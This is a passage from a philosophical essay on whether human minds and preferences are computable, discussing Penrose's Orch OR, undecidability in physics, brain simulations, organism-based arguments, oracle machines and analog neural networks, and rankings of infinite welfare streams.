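Penrose looks for the uncomputable step in physics that nobody has discovered yet. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, and when we measure it we find only one of them, apparently at random. Penrose suggests that gravity causes this collapse, even when nobody measures anything. If E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between two arrangements of matter, a superposition of them lasts for about

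t ≈ ħ/E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The more mass is in two places at once, the sooner the superposition collapses. In the 1990s, Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that such collapses occur in microtubules, hollow tubes of protein that help cells keep their shape, and that they play a part in conscious thought. They called the theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

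This requires the superposition to last until gravity ends it. In warm, wet surroundings, passing ions and molecules usually destroy superpositions much sooner, a process called decoherence. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a superposition in a microtubule would survive for about 10⁻¹³ seconds, and one of a neuron firing and not firing for about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Both times are far shorter than the thousandths of a second or longer that nerve cells take to do anything.

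Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a model nobody had proposed, with charges displaced much further than in Orch OR. Correcting for this and other differences, they calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They argued that ordered water and a gel around the microtubules could extend this to 0.01 to 0.1 seconds. That would be long enough for Orch OR, but the estimate depends on a shielding effect they inferred rather than measured.

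Several later experiments bear on parts of the theory:

- In 2021, Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported a search for the faint radiation that charged particles should emit if gravity causes collapse in the way that the simplest model, by Lajos Diósi and Penrose, describes. Their detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy recorded too little radiation for that model. Penrose's own proposal doesn't specify how the collapse unfolds, so it may not predict the radiation.
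- In 2024, Nathan Babcock and colleagues found evidence that molecules in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively, which is a quantum effect at room temperature. It is over in far less time than a nerve impulse takes.
- Also in 2024, Sana Khan and colleagues gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules, and the rats then took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that the anaesthetic acts partly on microtubules, whether or not anything quantum is going on in them.

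None of these experiments tested whether anything in the brain is uncomputable. Even if superpositions in microtubules lasted for hours, they would at most make the brain a quantum computer, and a Turing machine can compute whatever a quantum computer can, though perhaps far more slowly. If the outcome of each collapse were random, with the usual probabilities, the 1956 result would apply. So Tegmark's calculation, if right, refutes Orch OR, but whether brains are computable doesn't depend on it. Penrose needs a further law that makes the outcomes uncomputable, and he hasn't stated one.

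Myrvold thinks that a non-linear correction to quantum mechanics, of the kind Penrose has in mind, would be a plausible place to find uncomputable behaviour, since mathematicians have hardly studied computability in non-linear equations. But it is hard to say how powerful such a law would have to be. As Copeland notes, Penrose accepts that his argument against Turing machines works equally well against machines with an oracle for the halting problem, then against machines with an oracle for the halting problem of *those* machines, and so on. Penrose finds this alarming, and suggests that the physics of the mind might differ from all these machines without being able to decide every halting question.

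### A theory of everything and what it leaves undecided

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue directly from Gödel's theorems that physics is uncomputable. They treat a final theory of quantum gravity as a formal system with finitely many axioms, from which algorithms would derive space, time and everything in them. If the system is consistent and can express arithmetic, there are true sentences in its language that it can't prove. They identify these with physical facts, such as the exact microscopic states of certain black holes. They conclude that a complete theory needs a "non-algorithmic understanding" of truth in addition to its axioms, and that the universe can't be a computer simulation, because a simulation would have to be algorithmic.

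Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that they confuse what a system can prove with what it can do. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Any laptop can run it, but no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether that pattern will ever settle down. Computing the next step doesn't require that answer. In Copeland and Shagrir's terms, such undecidable questions would refute the super-bold thesis, but simulating the universe, or a brain, requires only the bold one. A blog post, *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation*, makes the same objection. Redden is wrong, though, to say that the Church-Turing thesis is why nobody has shown that a machine that can compute more than Turing's is physically possible, because the original thesis places no such limit on physics.

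Faizal and colleagues also rely on a theorem of Chaitin's, which they state as saying that a formal system can't decide any sentence whose shortest description is longer than a certain limit. This can't be right, because Peano Arithmetic proves "n = n" for every number n, including numbers with no short description. Chaitin proved that a system can't prove that any particular object's shortest description is longer than a certain limit. His theorem therefore doesn't make all complicated facts unprovable.

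They have better evidence in undecidable problems from physics, such as the spectral gap problem. A material has a spectral gap if there is a definite jump between its lowest energy level and the next one. Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf showed in 2015 that no algorithm can determine from a description of the forces between neighbouring atoms whether a material has such a gap. Their proof uses an infinite family of atomic lattices with highly artificial forces. With such forces, no algorithm can compute the size at which a growing lattice switches from having no gap to having one, but the energy levels of any finite lattice can be computed.

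The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, quoted in Skeptophilia's *The incomplete algorithm* (2025), objects that nobody has ever measured a provably uncomputable quantity, and that all the known examples involve a limit at infinity. It isn't clear how anybody could measure such a quantity, since a measurement gives finitely many digits and a program can print any finite list of digits.

Published reactions are mixed. Khan (2026) calls the work important in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, a letter in the journal that published the original article. Against Professional Philosophy's *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026) accepts that undecidability is a deep feature of physics, but describes an appeal to non-algorithmic understanding as closer to "theology or poetry". Kiefer (2024) had earlier concluded, more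 narrowly, in *Gödel's Undecidability Theorems and the Search for a Theory of Everything* that we can never decide whether a given theory is the final one unless space and time are fundamentally discrete.

The article by Faizal and colleagues adds no evidence about human minds. Its claim that people can grasp truths that no algorithm can reach comes from Lucas and Penrose, so anyone who rejects their arguments has no new reason to accept it.

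### Simulated worms and flies

If the bold thesis is true of brains, we might be able to confirm it by simulating one. Biologists have come closest with very small animals. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a map of their connections in 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, aims to simulate the whole animal. In 2024, a group in Beijing published a model with 136 of the neurons and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm wriggles towards simulated food.

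The map alone doesn't determine how the worm behaves. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the heads of living worms one at a time and measured how other neurons responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. Their 2023 results differed from the predictions of models based on the map, partly because neurons also influence each other by releasing chemicals that travel outside the mapped connections.

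The FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation in which nearly every neuron follows the same simple rule. The neuron adds up its inputs, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and starts again. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts also became active. The simulation also predicted which other neurons take part in feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of these predictions. The model left out hormones, learning and most differences between individual neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

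These are impressive results about how nervous systems work, but they provide little evidence about computability. When a simulation fails, as the early worm models did, missing measurements are much more likely to be the cause than an uncomputable process. Even successful simulations match only a limited number of behaviours, with limited precision. If some cell in the fly's brain could solve the halting problem, but the fly never used it to look for sugar, the simulation would have passed the same tests. Even a perfect match over the fly's whole life wouldn't rule out such a cell, because a program can reproduce any finite record.

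### A table for a whole life

This last point gives us an argument that people are computable, and the argument needs almost no physics. A program could store in a table every choice a woman makes and every choice she would make in other circumstances. Suppose her senses take in at most ten billion bits per second and she lives for at most 120 years. Then she receives fewer than 4 × 10¹⁹ bits, so the number of different streams of input she could receive is finite, at most about 2 to the power 4 × 10¹⁹. The table has a row for every such stream up to every moment, and each row lists what she would do next, or the probability of each thing she might do, to as many decimal places as we like.

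Such a table would not fit into the observable universe, but a Turing machine's unlimited tape can hold it. By looking up the right row, the machine can reproduce everything the woman would do in any life she could have.

Physics supports the assumption that what she can take in and remember is finite. Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on how much information a region of a given size and energy can contain. For a human brain, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, and the brain surely stores far less.

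This argument proves too much, because it would hold even if the woman had an oracle for the halting problem in her head. In 120 years she could still read only finitely many programs, each of finite length, and the table would contain the right answer for every one of them. A Turing machine with that table would give the same answers as she does. Computability requires only that the table exists, even though we might not be able to find it. So even Penrose could accept that people are computable in this sense, and the first premise of the transfer argument becomes nearly trivial.

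But if we accept the premise for this reason, we can't use it to exclude any pattern of choice. The proofs that certain rankings are uncomputable all depend on infinitely many cases. No algorithm can rank all programs as the collector would like to, but a table can correctly rank every pair of programs she could read in her lifetime. If we count only the cases that could come up in her life, a computable agent can make all the choices she would like to make. If we count all programs, the first premise has to be about what she would do with endless time and memory, and the argument from finiteness no longer supports it.

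To say what she would do with endless time, we have to decide how to extend her. We might give her an unlimited supply of notebooks and replace her neurons with new ones of the same kind as they wear out. If the laws that govern her brain and the probabilities of any chance events in it are computable, then this extended woman is computable too, and she will misjudge or never settle some programs. That conclusion relies on the bold thesis, so the questions about waves, coins and collapse matter here. The bold thesis is probably true of brains if we state it in terms of probabilities, because so far nobody has found an uncomputable process in ordinary matter that could affect what a person does.

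The table also lists only what the collector would do. Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine that held a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a vast table would not be intelligent, although its behaviour would be indistinguishable from a person's. For a mentalist, the same could be true of wanting something. In one row, the collector keeps a program for a year and swaps it for another on the day it stops. A machine that followed the table would make the same swap. If that machine wants nothing, computing everything she does isn't enough to have her preferences, and we need to know what else is required.

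## An organism that settles what is relevant to it

Some biologists and philosophers think a machine with such a table has no goals of its own because it isn't alive. On their view, an agent can have its own goals only if it has to keep itself in existence, and no algorithm can completely capture how living things do that. If they are right, human minds aren't computable, because human preferences depend on this process of self-maintenance. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) defends this view for all organisms, from bacteria to people.

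### Picking out what matters

The argument starts from Savage's distinction between small worlds and large ones. In a small world, such as a game of chess, the rules settle every possible position, move and goal before play begins. Organisms live in a large world, for which nobody has such rules. Suppose a woman in her kitchen smells smoke. The oven matters, and perhaps the neighbour's barbecue, but not the colour of the curtains or the price of tea. She turns to the oven at once, without first considering the irrelevant things and dismissing them.

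Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization, and argue that it must happen before any algorithm can start. An algorithm needs a problem with a defined starting point, goal and set of permitted actions, which a smell of smoke doesn't yet provide. Rules of thumb such as "check the oven first" don't help, because she must already have picked out the relevant features to recognise that the rule applies. She can't look those features up in a list either, because nobody can say in advance which features of the world might ever matter, and the ones that do have no property in common.

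Using a program to search for the best set of features to consider also leads to a regress. The program needs a list of candidate sets to search through, but choosing that list is another search, which needs its own list, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms, which do pick out what matters, can't be doing it by computation.

The regress shows that an agent can't settle everything by searching for the best answer, but a program can begin with a response that nobody calculated, as a bacterium does. A bacterium finds food by changing direction less often while the sugar around it is increasing. Jaeger and colleagues count this as relevance realization, and describe it as an evolved automatism, the product of trial and error over countless generations. A program can do the same with a single rule, which is to keep going if there is more sugar than a moment ago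 and otherwise turn in a random direction. Neither the bacterium nor the program has to work out which features of the water to consider. People may stop the regress in the same way, with far more complicated responses that evolution and experience have given them.

Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the programmer chose sugar, whereas the bacterium's descendants may come to respond to something nobody had listed. They believe evolution keeps creating possibilities that nobody could have stated beforehand.

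### Uses for an engine block

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) makes a similar point with an engine block. Its job is to drive a car, but it can also serve as a paperweight or a tractor chassis, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. According to the paper, nobody can list all its uses, and no use follows from another, so someone who knows that it holds down paper can't deduce that it opens coconuts.

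A planning program could work out that an engine block can crack open a coconut, but only if its data included the facts that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that coconuts are breakable, and that breakable things break when they hit such corners. Roli and colleagues compare a program's possibilities to those of a box of Lego. The bricks allow a huge number of combinations, but they fit together only in ways the manufacturer planned. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can join and reshape them in ways no list of parts covers, and Roli and colleagues think that algorithms can't improvise like this.

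However, something can be impossible to list in advance without being uncomputable. A short program could print every possible English text, shortest first, and its output would eventually include every use that anyone will ever describe. Picking out the texts that describe real uses would be much harder, partly because what counts as a use is vague. But the theorems about uncomputability concern sets with exact boundaries, such as the set of programs that halt. If the uses of an engine block don't form such a set, no theorem shows that they are uncomputable. Jaeger and colleagues similarly write that if we can't completely formalize organisms, it no longer makes sense to ask whether organisms are computable. That would make the transfer argument's first premise meaningless rather than false.

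The comparison with Lego also depends on how finely the program describes the bricks. A program can represent a cut brick if it simulates the plastic's molecules, because cutting only moves molecules apart, but not if it represents only whole bricks. Similarly, a detailed enough simulation of the molecules in a garage would show the coconut breaking, even though its data contained no entry for corners, coconuts or uses. If the simulation included a person, it would also show her getting the idea, provided that her ideas depend on what happens in her brain and that the simulation models her brain accurately.

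Roli and colleagues add that an AI program's inputs entirely determine its outputs, whereas an organism also acts from its own history. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replied that this history is just memory, which language models also have. Even the program that displayed −10 until it detected a button press had some memory, because it had to keep track of whether the button had already been pressed.

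### Rosen's circle

An older argument comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who developed his theory of organisms from 1958 onwards. A car factory doesn't make the robots on its assembly line, but a cell makes its own enzymes, the proteins that speed up its chemical reactions, using reactions that depend on other enzymes. The cell takes in matter and energy from outside, but it produces everything that makes its parts. Rosen called such systems closed to efficient causation, after Aristotle's term for whatever produces a thing, such as the sculptor who makes a statue.

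In Rosen's simplest model, a metabolism f turns food a into products b, and a repair process Φ uses b to make f again. Something then has to make Φ again, and something else has to make that, which threatens an endless series of makers. Rosen closed the circle by letting b determine how f gives rise to Φ. Written loosely, the model is

f(a) = b,  Φ(b) = f,  b(f) = Φ

Rosen concluded that no algorithm can completely model a system that contains such a circle. Jaeger and colleagues call this his most famous conjecture, but describe his argument for it as mathematically rigorous.

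Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart replied in a 2009 paper, *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, by expressing Rosen's condition in the lambda calculus. Church used this notation to define computability, and it can express exactly the functions that Turing machines can compute. Rosen's circle looks suspicious in standard set theory, where no function can be one of its own inputs, but in the lambda calculus everything is a function and can take any function, including itself, as input.

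A toy program that returns itself whatever input we give it shows why this helps. If a, b, f and Φ are all this program, all three equations are true, and any laptop can run it. It is useless as a model of a cell, because the same program fills all four roles, but it shows that circularity alone doesn't prevent something from being computed. Rosen's followers would need some further property of cells to rule out computable models.

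Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, who extended Rosen's theory, points out that none of the parts that build a cell can start working until all the others are present. Programs that call one another depend on each other in the same way, so a computer loads them together. Cells today also start with these parts in place, because each comes from another cell.

Someone might still object that a person has to write the program and a computer has to run it, so the program's real makers are outside the circle. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) goes further, claiming that anything other than the physical process itself is still a simulation. Even if this is true, it only distinguishes a cell from a model of a cell. A model of a waterfall can correctly show where the water goes without being made of water.

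### Simulating and computing

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, illustrate this distinction with the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. Two weights spin with the engine. When the engine runs too fast, they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows it down. A program can calculate all this, but few people would say that the governor itself calculates anything. Saying that computation can model a system is therefore a weaker claim than saying that the system performs a computation, and Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands prefer the weaker description.

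Jaeger and colleagues also separate the two claims. They accept that algorithms can approximate aspects of an organism and deny only that an algorithm could capture everything an organism might do. But this denial is hard to reconcile with their insistence that their account needs no new forces or laws of physics. By Baez's theorem, the electrical forces behind most of a cell's chemistry have computable effects. A simulation that started from a cell's molecules would produce enzymes and membranes without having a category for either. If greater accuracy couldn't fix the simulation's errors, either the real molecules would be departing from the known laws, or those laws would be uncomputable in some respect that the theorem doesn't cover. Jaeger and colleagues don't say where either would happen.

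They are more concerned with explanation than with prediction. We might calculate what every molecule in a bacterium does and still not understand why the bacterium swims towards sugar, so biologists have good reason to talk about goals. But the transfer argument is about which preferences an agent can have, however those are best explained.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands look for the uncomputable step in physics and find no proof of one. They point out that every proof of undecidability in physics relies on some form of infinity, such as the infinite lattices in the spectral gap proof. These proofs concern mathematical models, so nobody has shown that anything in nature is undecidable.

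They still suspect that minds exploit something uncomputable. They cite an experiment in which Garvie and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design transistor circuits for a robot that steers by sight. The circuits came to depend on quirks of the chip they evolved on. They worked much worse on another chip, or even elsewhere on the same one, and neither simplified circuits nor algorithms based on a detailed analysis reproduced their behavior. The experiment shows why crude models of brains may fail, but it gives little reason to think that the circuits were uncomputable, since a finer simulation of the same transistors might have included the quirks.

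Their main example is agency, the ability to decide what to do. If every cognitive process is computable, they argue, each brain state follows mechanically from the one before, which leaves no room for anyone to make a decision. But this argument depends on determinism rather than computability. A Turing machine with an oracle follows its rules as strictly as one without, so an uncomputable mind could be just as mechanical and have no more room for decisions. A program that tosses a coin isn't deterministic, but nobody decides how the coin lands.

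Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands offer their proposal as a conjecture. They conclude that mathematics alone gives no reason to assert or rule out uncomputable processes in living things, and that dismissing the possibility would be wrong. Their conclusion is fair, but it adds no physical evidence about brains.

### Preferences that change along the way

Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind ...*, object to treating Turing machines as a complete picture of computation, though they accept every limit on what Turing machines can compute and propose no machine that exceeds those limits. A textbook Turing machine receives its whole input at the start, works on it on its own and prints a result, much like an early computer with a stack of punched cards.

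Unlike people, a Turing machine doesn't interact with its surroundings, run several processes at once, operate in real time or examine its own processing. These are four of the seven features that Petters and Jung say it lacks. None of the seven changes which functions are computable, but each adds to what a system can represent and do. Petters and Jung compare Turing machines to bricks. One kind of brick may be as good as another for building houses, but it doesn't follow that all houses are equivalent.

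Interaction is the feature that matters most for preferences. In a typical psychology experiment, a participant's response to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. Outside the laboratory, a woman who turns her head changes what she sees, and her choices can change what she likes. If she moves from the mountains to a fishing village, she may come to love herring, which she would never have tried had she stayed.

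A utility function leaves all this out, because it takes a complete outcome and returns a number. No program inside her today could output how much she will value herring in ten years, since that depends on inputs she hasn't received yet. But a program can simulate her by reading her inputs as they arrive and computing each response from her history so far. The table for a whole life works the same way. So if someone's preferences develop, "computable" has to describe the rule that leads from her history to her choices, rather than a fixed set of scores.

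With that definition, she could be computable and still answer every question about halting programs correctly by asking a friend with an oracle. A program that could ask the same friend could also answer them correctly. Speed matters in practice, because a simulation that takes a year to work through one second of her life can't catch a falling cup, although it can still work out that she would have caught it.

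### Whether a simulation could want anything

Roli and colleagues write that "algorithms cannot want anything", because wanting something means having goals that matter to oneself. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) argues that living things can set such goals because they manufacture themselves. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it keeps the bacterium alive, and poison is bad because it destroys it. On this view, a program has no such stake, and any purpose it has comes from outside. Jaeger and colleagues add that a system that can't perish, or at least be damaged, has no reason to act.

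A simulated pocket calculator really does add, but a simulated storm, as Searle observed, makes nobody wet. Whether a simulated organism would have a stake in anything depends on which of these wanting resembles. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that critics who say simulated consciousness isn't the real thing must identify what the simulation lacks and explain why consciousness requires it.

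Jaeger and colleagues point out that organisms manufacture themselves and can die. This may well explain why wanting evolved, but it is less clear that wanting requires it. Suppose a woman who prefers coffee to tea became invulnerable overnight and no longer needed food or shelter. She would presumably still prefer coffee the next morning. Many other things that people want have nothing to do with staying alive. People plant woods that they hope will outlast them, and some give their lives for a cause. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that true intentions arose at higher levels of organization, which evolution built on the basic one, but they call this speculative.

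But suppose they are right that a program can't want anything. Then the transfer argument's second premise is true of every kind of preference, including a preference for coffee over tea. If the first premise means only that a Turing machine could simulate people, the argument would prove that people want nothing at all. The argument fails because "computable" means "able to be simulated by a program" in the first premise and "only a program" in the second.

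The argument must use "computable" in one sense throughout, and which sense it needs depends on what a preference is. If having a preference means being disposed to choose in a certain way, simulation is enough, whether or not anything in the collector's head is an algorithm. If it means storing a routine that scores outcomes, she would have to run the routine herself. Jaeger and colleagues deny that organisms work by running algorithms, which suggests that she has no such routine, rather than an uncomputable one. If having a preference means aiming at something that she may be unable to check, their account could explain who is able to have aims but not what they can aim at, since a bacterium maintains itself just as the collector does and seeks only more sugar.

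## Which preferences a mind beyond Turing machines could have

Penrose holds that no algorithm captures what mathematicians can see to be true, and Jaeger and colleagues hold that none fully captures an organism. If either claim is right about people, the transfer argument's first premise is false. But that alone doesn't show that people can have any of the excluded preferences, because a mind could do something no Turing machine can and still be no better at telling which of the collector's programs run forever. To test whether a mind could have these preferences, we need a definite model of one that can do more than a Turing machine.

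### Turing's oracle machines

Turing described the standard model of computation beyond Turing machines in 1939. An oracle machine can do everything an ordinary Turing machine can, and it can also write a question on its tape and receive a yes or no from an oracle in the next step. Turing didn't explain how the oracle works, except to say that it couldn't be a machine. Like an ordinary Turing machine, an oracle machine follows a finite list of rules, and by the time it halts it has written finitely many questions, each of finite length.

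The collector can sort all her programs if she has an oracle for the halting problem, by asking it about each one. But machines with this oracle can't solve their own halting problem. The old proof still works if we give program D, which does the opposite of what H predicts, access to the oracle as well. An oracle for this second problem would allow more powerful machines with a third halting problem, and so on without end. Logicians call these levels the arithmetical hierarchy.

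### Neural networks with exact weights

In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proposed a model that looks more like a brain, a network with a fixed number of artificial neurons. At each step, every neuron multiplies the signals it receives by fixed numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. It passes on the sum, but replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), such networks are essentially finite automata if the weights are whole numbers, and they can simulate any Turing machine if the weights are fractions. If the weights can be any real numbers, the networks can do more than Turing machines can.

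The extra power comes from the digits of a weight. Suppose we number all programs and write a weight w in base 4, where the places after the point stand for quarters, sixteenths and so on. We make digit k a 3 if program k halts and a 1 if it doesn't. A neuron that calculates 4w − 2 then outputs 1 if the first digit is 3 and 0 if it is 1, because that value is above 1 in the first case and at most 0 in the second. Another neuron calculates 4w minus the first digit, which moves all the other digits one place to the left. After k rounds, the network has read digit k, which shows whether program k halts.

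One weight can store the answers to any list of yes-or-no questions in this way. There are 2ⁿ possible questions of n bits, so finding the right digit can take exponential time, but given that time the networks can answer every question. In polynomial time they can read only polynomially many digits, and they must use those same digits for all 2ⁿ questions. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes networks with this time limit as equivalent to a polynomial-time Turing machine that receives a polynomially long piece of advice for each n. Such networks can still solve some uncomputable problems. If we ask whether program k halts by writing k strokes, the question is k symbols long, and the network can answer it in polynomial time. If we write k in binary, polynomial time isn't enough for all programs, because some computable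 problems can't be solved in polynomial time with any polynomial amount of advice, and we can quickly translate those problems into questions about halting.

The answer for program 1,000 changes the weight by less than 1/10⁶⁰⁰. The best atomic clocks are accurate to about one part in 10¹⁸, and a weight with that accuracy would store the answers for about 30 programs. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that, under fairly general assumptions, such a network with even a tiny amount of noise can compute no more than a finite automaton can. Noise makes the network behave almost identically in states that are close together. Since all its signals lie between 0 and 1, it can reliably distinguish only finitely many groups of states. Someone with noisy neurons and unlimited notebooks can still compute whatever a Turing machine can, but noise makes the far digits of the weights unusable.

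The logician Martin Davis objected that the networks compute uncomputable functions only because someone has already put uncomputable numbers into the weights. The network in the example looks up whether a program halts instead of working it out. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* also covers networks whose weights change over time, which are equally powerful in polynomial time. A weight that switches between two values could store the answers in the timing of its switches, so small errors in its value wouldn't matter. But the timing would then have to follow an uncomputable pattern, and Davis could raise the same objection to that.

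A brain might have uncomputable weights by chance, without anyone putting the numbers in, but the probability that any program could use such random weights to solve the halting problem is zero. This follows from the 1956 result on machines that toss coins, because a weight with random digits is equivalent to an endless series of coin tosses. Natural selection couldn't favour the right digits either, except perhaps the first few, because the others make no difference in any organism's lifetime.

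### What a halting oracle brings back

There is little reason to expect such weights in a brain, but suppose the collector has a reliable halting oracle in her head. She can work out her ranking for every pair of programs. The quiz contestant, with the same oracle, can win £1,000 every time, because the program that was sure to defeat her had to simulate her, and no ordinary program can simulate her once she has the oracle.

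The wish for a button press also becomes easier to evaluate if worlds are given as programs that print one bit per day. The agent writes a second program that runs the first and stops as soon as it prints a 1, then asks the oracle whether this second program ever stops. The utility is 10 if it does and −10 otherwise. Rice's theorem no longer rules this out, because its proof relies on the halting problem being unsolvable. The oracle also handles Kosoy's example, in which a random program presses the button with probability Ω. To find out whether Ω is above some fraction, the agent asks whether a program that adds up the probabilities of all halting programs ever gets past that fraction.

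A mind with a halting oracle could also decide whether it is indifferent between two options with computable utilities. Each utility has a program that prints better and better approximations of it. A third program can compare the approximations and halt once they are too far apart for the utilities to be equal. It halts exactly when the agent isn't indifferent, so the agent can find out by asking the oracle once whether the program halts. A lemma in Leike's (2016) thesis on ideal learning agents, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, implies that the same is true at every level of the hierarchy. If a machine can compute two numbers with some oracle, the next stronger oracle is enough to compare them. But a mind whose utilities depend on the halting oracle would again have ties that it couldn't confirm with that oracle alone.

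It is also easy to state a wish that a halting oracle can't evaluate. Suppose a woman with such an oracle wants somebody to press the button again and again, without end. Her oracle isn't enough, even for worlds that come as programs. The argument starts with an ordinary program that imitates the oracle. It assumes that every other program runs forever, and changes its answer if it sees one halt. Any calculation with the oracle asks only finitely many questions, so the program will eventually have all those answers right. Therefore, whenever the woman could reach a verdict, an ordinary program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on it.

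Suppose a program W prints a world and can refer to its own text. For each day n, it calculates the nth guess about W. If the guess is that the presses end, W prints a press for that day, and if the guess is that they go on forever, it doesn't. If the guesses settle on the presses ending, there is a press every day from then on. If they settle on the presses going on forever, the presses stop. The woman's verdict on W is wrong in both cases.

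The next stronger oracle could evaluate her wish. It could also identify the programs that stop on every input. An uncomputable mind would need to do this to use the rapidly shrinking probabilities that avoid de Blanc's theorem. But machines with the stronger oracle have a halting problem of their own, and somebody could collect the ones that run forever. If an agent could have only preferences it can evaluate, every mind in the hierarchy would lack some preference that takes one line to state. So the collector's trouble probably isn't specific to Turing machines.

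### Why no oracle can score an endless record

So far the agent has received each world as a program. If it instead receives the world as an endless string of bits, no oracle lets it compute the button's utility. The earlier proof needs only a small addition to show this. When a machine with an oracle halts on the all-zero world, it has read no bits past some day n. If the only press comes on day n + 1, the machine reads the same bits, so it makes the same oracle queries, gets the same answers and again prints a number close to −10.

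The same argument shows that any function an oracle machine can compute on endless strings is continuous. Ziegler, in *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity*, also proves the converse, that for every continuous function on endless strings, some oracle lets a machine compute it. For a utility function, the oracle can be a table that lists, for every finite beginning of a world, the range of utilities still possible after it. The machine looks up longer and longer beginnings until the range is narrow enough, which always happens because the function is continuous.

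With the right oracle, an agent can therefore compute any continuous utility function, including the one in which a 1 in position k adds 1/2ᵏ if program k halts, but no oracle lets it compute one with a jump. There is still a cut-off date after which almost nothing matters to the agent, though it may need the oracle to work out the date. It may also still be unable to confirm a tie between two options if it has to read a probability digit by digit.

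An agent without an oracle can display −10 until it sees a press and then switch to 10, but this relies on a record without errors. Suppose the agent reads a log in which somebody may correct entries later, and must eventually settle on the right verdict. A prankster can enter a press on day 1, wait until the agent's verdict is "pressed", and delete the entry. Once the verdict has changed to "never pressed", the prankster does the same with day 2, and so on. Each entry changes at most twice and the corrected log contains no press, but the agent keeps changing its verdict forever. An oracle doesn't help either. Ziegler reports a theorem of this kind for functions of real numbers, which Vasco Brattka and Peter Hertling proved and which surprised people in the field.

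To evaluate the button's utility on an endless string, a mind would have to take in the whole string. The traveller in a spacetime where endless computation fits into an hour could do this by having the second computer watch the button. In *Revising Type-2 Computation and Degrees of Discontinuity*, Ziegler considers machines that guess. Such a machine could guess either the day the button is pressed or that it never will be, then check the guess against the record and give up if it finds a mistake. Only the runs that never give up count, and they all lead to the right utility. Ziegler places the power of these machines at the first level of the analytical hierarchy, which lies above the entire arithmetical hierarchy. But someone following a run that guessed "never" could not tell, while the button remained unpressed, whether the run would count.

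### Endless generations

Some rankings are further out of reach than the button's utility. Suppose a trustee has to choose between policies that affect an endless series of generations, and describes each policy by a stream of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each generation's well-being. She holds two principles:

- If two generations swap their levels of well-being, the outcome is neither better nor worse.
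- If at least one generation is better off and none is worse off, the outcome is better.

The mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey defended the first principle in 1928, writing that preferring earlier enjoyments to later ones arises "merely from the weakness of the imagination". Economists usually discount the future anyway, which gives them a complete ranking that a computer can calculate. A table in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers 2014) shows how little weight this gives distant generations. At a discount rate of 1.4% a year, spending a dollar today is better than investing it for people 200 years from now unless they get at least $16, or $206 at a rate of 2.7%.

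The trustee wants a ranking of all streams that is complete, transitive and consistent with both of her principles. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no utility function can represent such a ranking. To see why, we number the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let A(r) be the stream that gives generation n a 1 if qₙ is less than r and a 0 otherwise. Let B(r) be the same stream with one more generation raised from 0 to 1, which makes it better than A(r). If s is greater than r, then A(s) is better than B(r). This is because infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so after at most one swap A(s) is at least as good as B(r) for every generation and better for some. The utilities of A(r) and B(r) would therefore be the endpoints of an interval, and the intervals for different values of r would not overlap. Each interval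 would contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions.

A ranking can exist without a utility function, and Svensson (1980) proved in *Equity Among Generations* that complete rankings of this kind exist. The proof starts from the pairs that the two principles settle, where finitely many swaps turn one stream into something at least as good as the other for every generation. To settle the rest, we could pick an open pair, decide it either way, add everything that follows by transitivity, and repeat. We would finish if there were finitely many streams, but there are uncountably many, so the proof needs the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many choices have been made without giving a rule for making them. The trustee therefore can't learn from the proof which of two policies to prefer when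 the principles leave the pair open.

### Why nobody can describe the ranking

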